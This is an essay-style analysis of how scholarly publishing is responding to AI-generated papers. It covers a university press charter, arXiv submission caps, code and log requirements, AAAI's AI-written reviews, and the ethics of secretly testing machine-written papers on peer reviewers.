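In November 2026, seven university presses led by Cambridge and Bristol launched the University Press Charter. Signatories commit to put quality and integrity above volume, keep human judgment at the centre of AI use, be open about the value and cost of publishing, and fairly recognise work such as peer review. Lord's (2026) press release, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, counted 108 publishers from 26 countries. In the same week, the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement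 of University Press Charter* (2026) gave 138 from 31 countries. The principles are broad, and a press could sign without changing how it reviews manuscripts. The commitment on volume may be the most important, since a publisher paid per article has a reason to accept more.

### Which remedy for which harm

Limiting how many papers a researcher can submit protects readers' time but does little else. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's cap makes the supply of science depend on how many volunteers are available, and that research remains human if people choose the questions and judge the results, however fast AI helps them work. Avasthi also points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. This penalises a productive researcher when a moderator wrongly rejects a good paper, but it also gives authors a reason to hold back weak ones. A cap could even raise the share of false findings,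 because a researcher who has ten results but can submit only two will probably choose the most striking, and striking results are more likely to be flukes.

Code and logs address false findings more directly. Access to them raised the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' fault detector from 51% to 74%, and CodeScientist's worst errors were visible only in its programs. They are weaker evidence against deliberate fraud, because a language model can also write plausible logs. To detect made-up logs, someone would have to re-run the experiment, which is feasible for a small program but not for a clinical trial. Requiring code and logs would also shift some of the work of checking to the people who submit, who would have to prepare a working package. Agents are increasingly good at such work, so the effort involved may not remain a deterrent.

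Separate venues would let readers know which papers are automated and let researchers study those papers without mixing them into the ordinary record. But these venues depend on authors labeling their papers honestly, and the disclosure figures give little reason to expect that. An author who believes an automated paper could pass at a prestigious journal gains nothing by sending it to a separate venue.

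AAAI has tried using AI to help reviewers. In under 24 hours, its GPT-5 pipeline wrote one extra review for each of the 22,977 papers. According to Verma, participants found the reviews useful, especially for checking technical accuracy, though some thought they dwelt on minor points. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it had not. Using a model to decide whether to accept papers is riskier than using it to alert people to mistakes, since four of the six OpenAI models in a test Verma led accepted nearly all of 137 conference papers.

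Others would judge a paper only on its quality, regardless of where it came from. This view has merit because a result is equally true whether a person or a machine found it. AI content has grown fastest in countries where English is not the main language, so a penalty for AI-assisted prose would fall hardest on people who use AI to overcome a language disadvantage. An unenforceable rule would also mainly burden the honest researchers who follow it.

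Reviewers who see only a paper's text have to assume that the experiments took place as described. If an automated system did the work, that assumption needs checking, and reviewers who know the paper's origin know where to look. Quality is the right standard for acceptance, but reviewers can apply it only if authors provide enough evidence to test the claims. When authors do, the paper's origin matters much less.

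### Testing reviewers without telling them

Developers who want to know whether a machine-written paper can pass peer review may be tempted to submit one secretly. Reviewers who know about a test may read more suspiciously than usual, so a secret test would give a more realistic result.

If a company secretly tests a machine-written paper on reviewers, they become subjects in an experiment they never agreed to. The company uses time they gave to help colleagues and their field for its own research or publicity. The paper may also take a place from other authors or delay their reviews. If the developers don't withdraw it, readers may later rely on it. One test takes a few hours of reviewing, but dozens of companies could run such tests.

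The AI Scientist workshop test avoided most of these problems because it had ethics approval, and reviewers knew they might receive machine-written papers and could opt out. General notice probably makes reviewers a little more suspicious, but the test stays mostly realistic because they don't know which papers are machine-written. A test without notice would need a stronger justification, such as a question that notice would make impossible to answer. Wanting to announce that a paper passed would not be enough. Such a test would also need independent approval and an explanation to the reviewers afterwards.

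Reviewers should also be honest with authors about using AI. Many publishers forbid reviewers to upload unpublished manuscripts to AI tools because the manuscripts are confidential, and an author who expects a human expert has not agreed to a review by a chatbot. AAAI was open about its AI reviews and provided them in addition to human ones, so authors could tell which was which.
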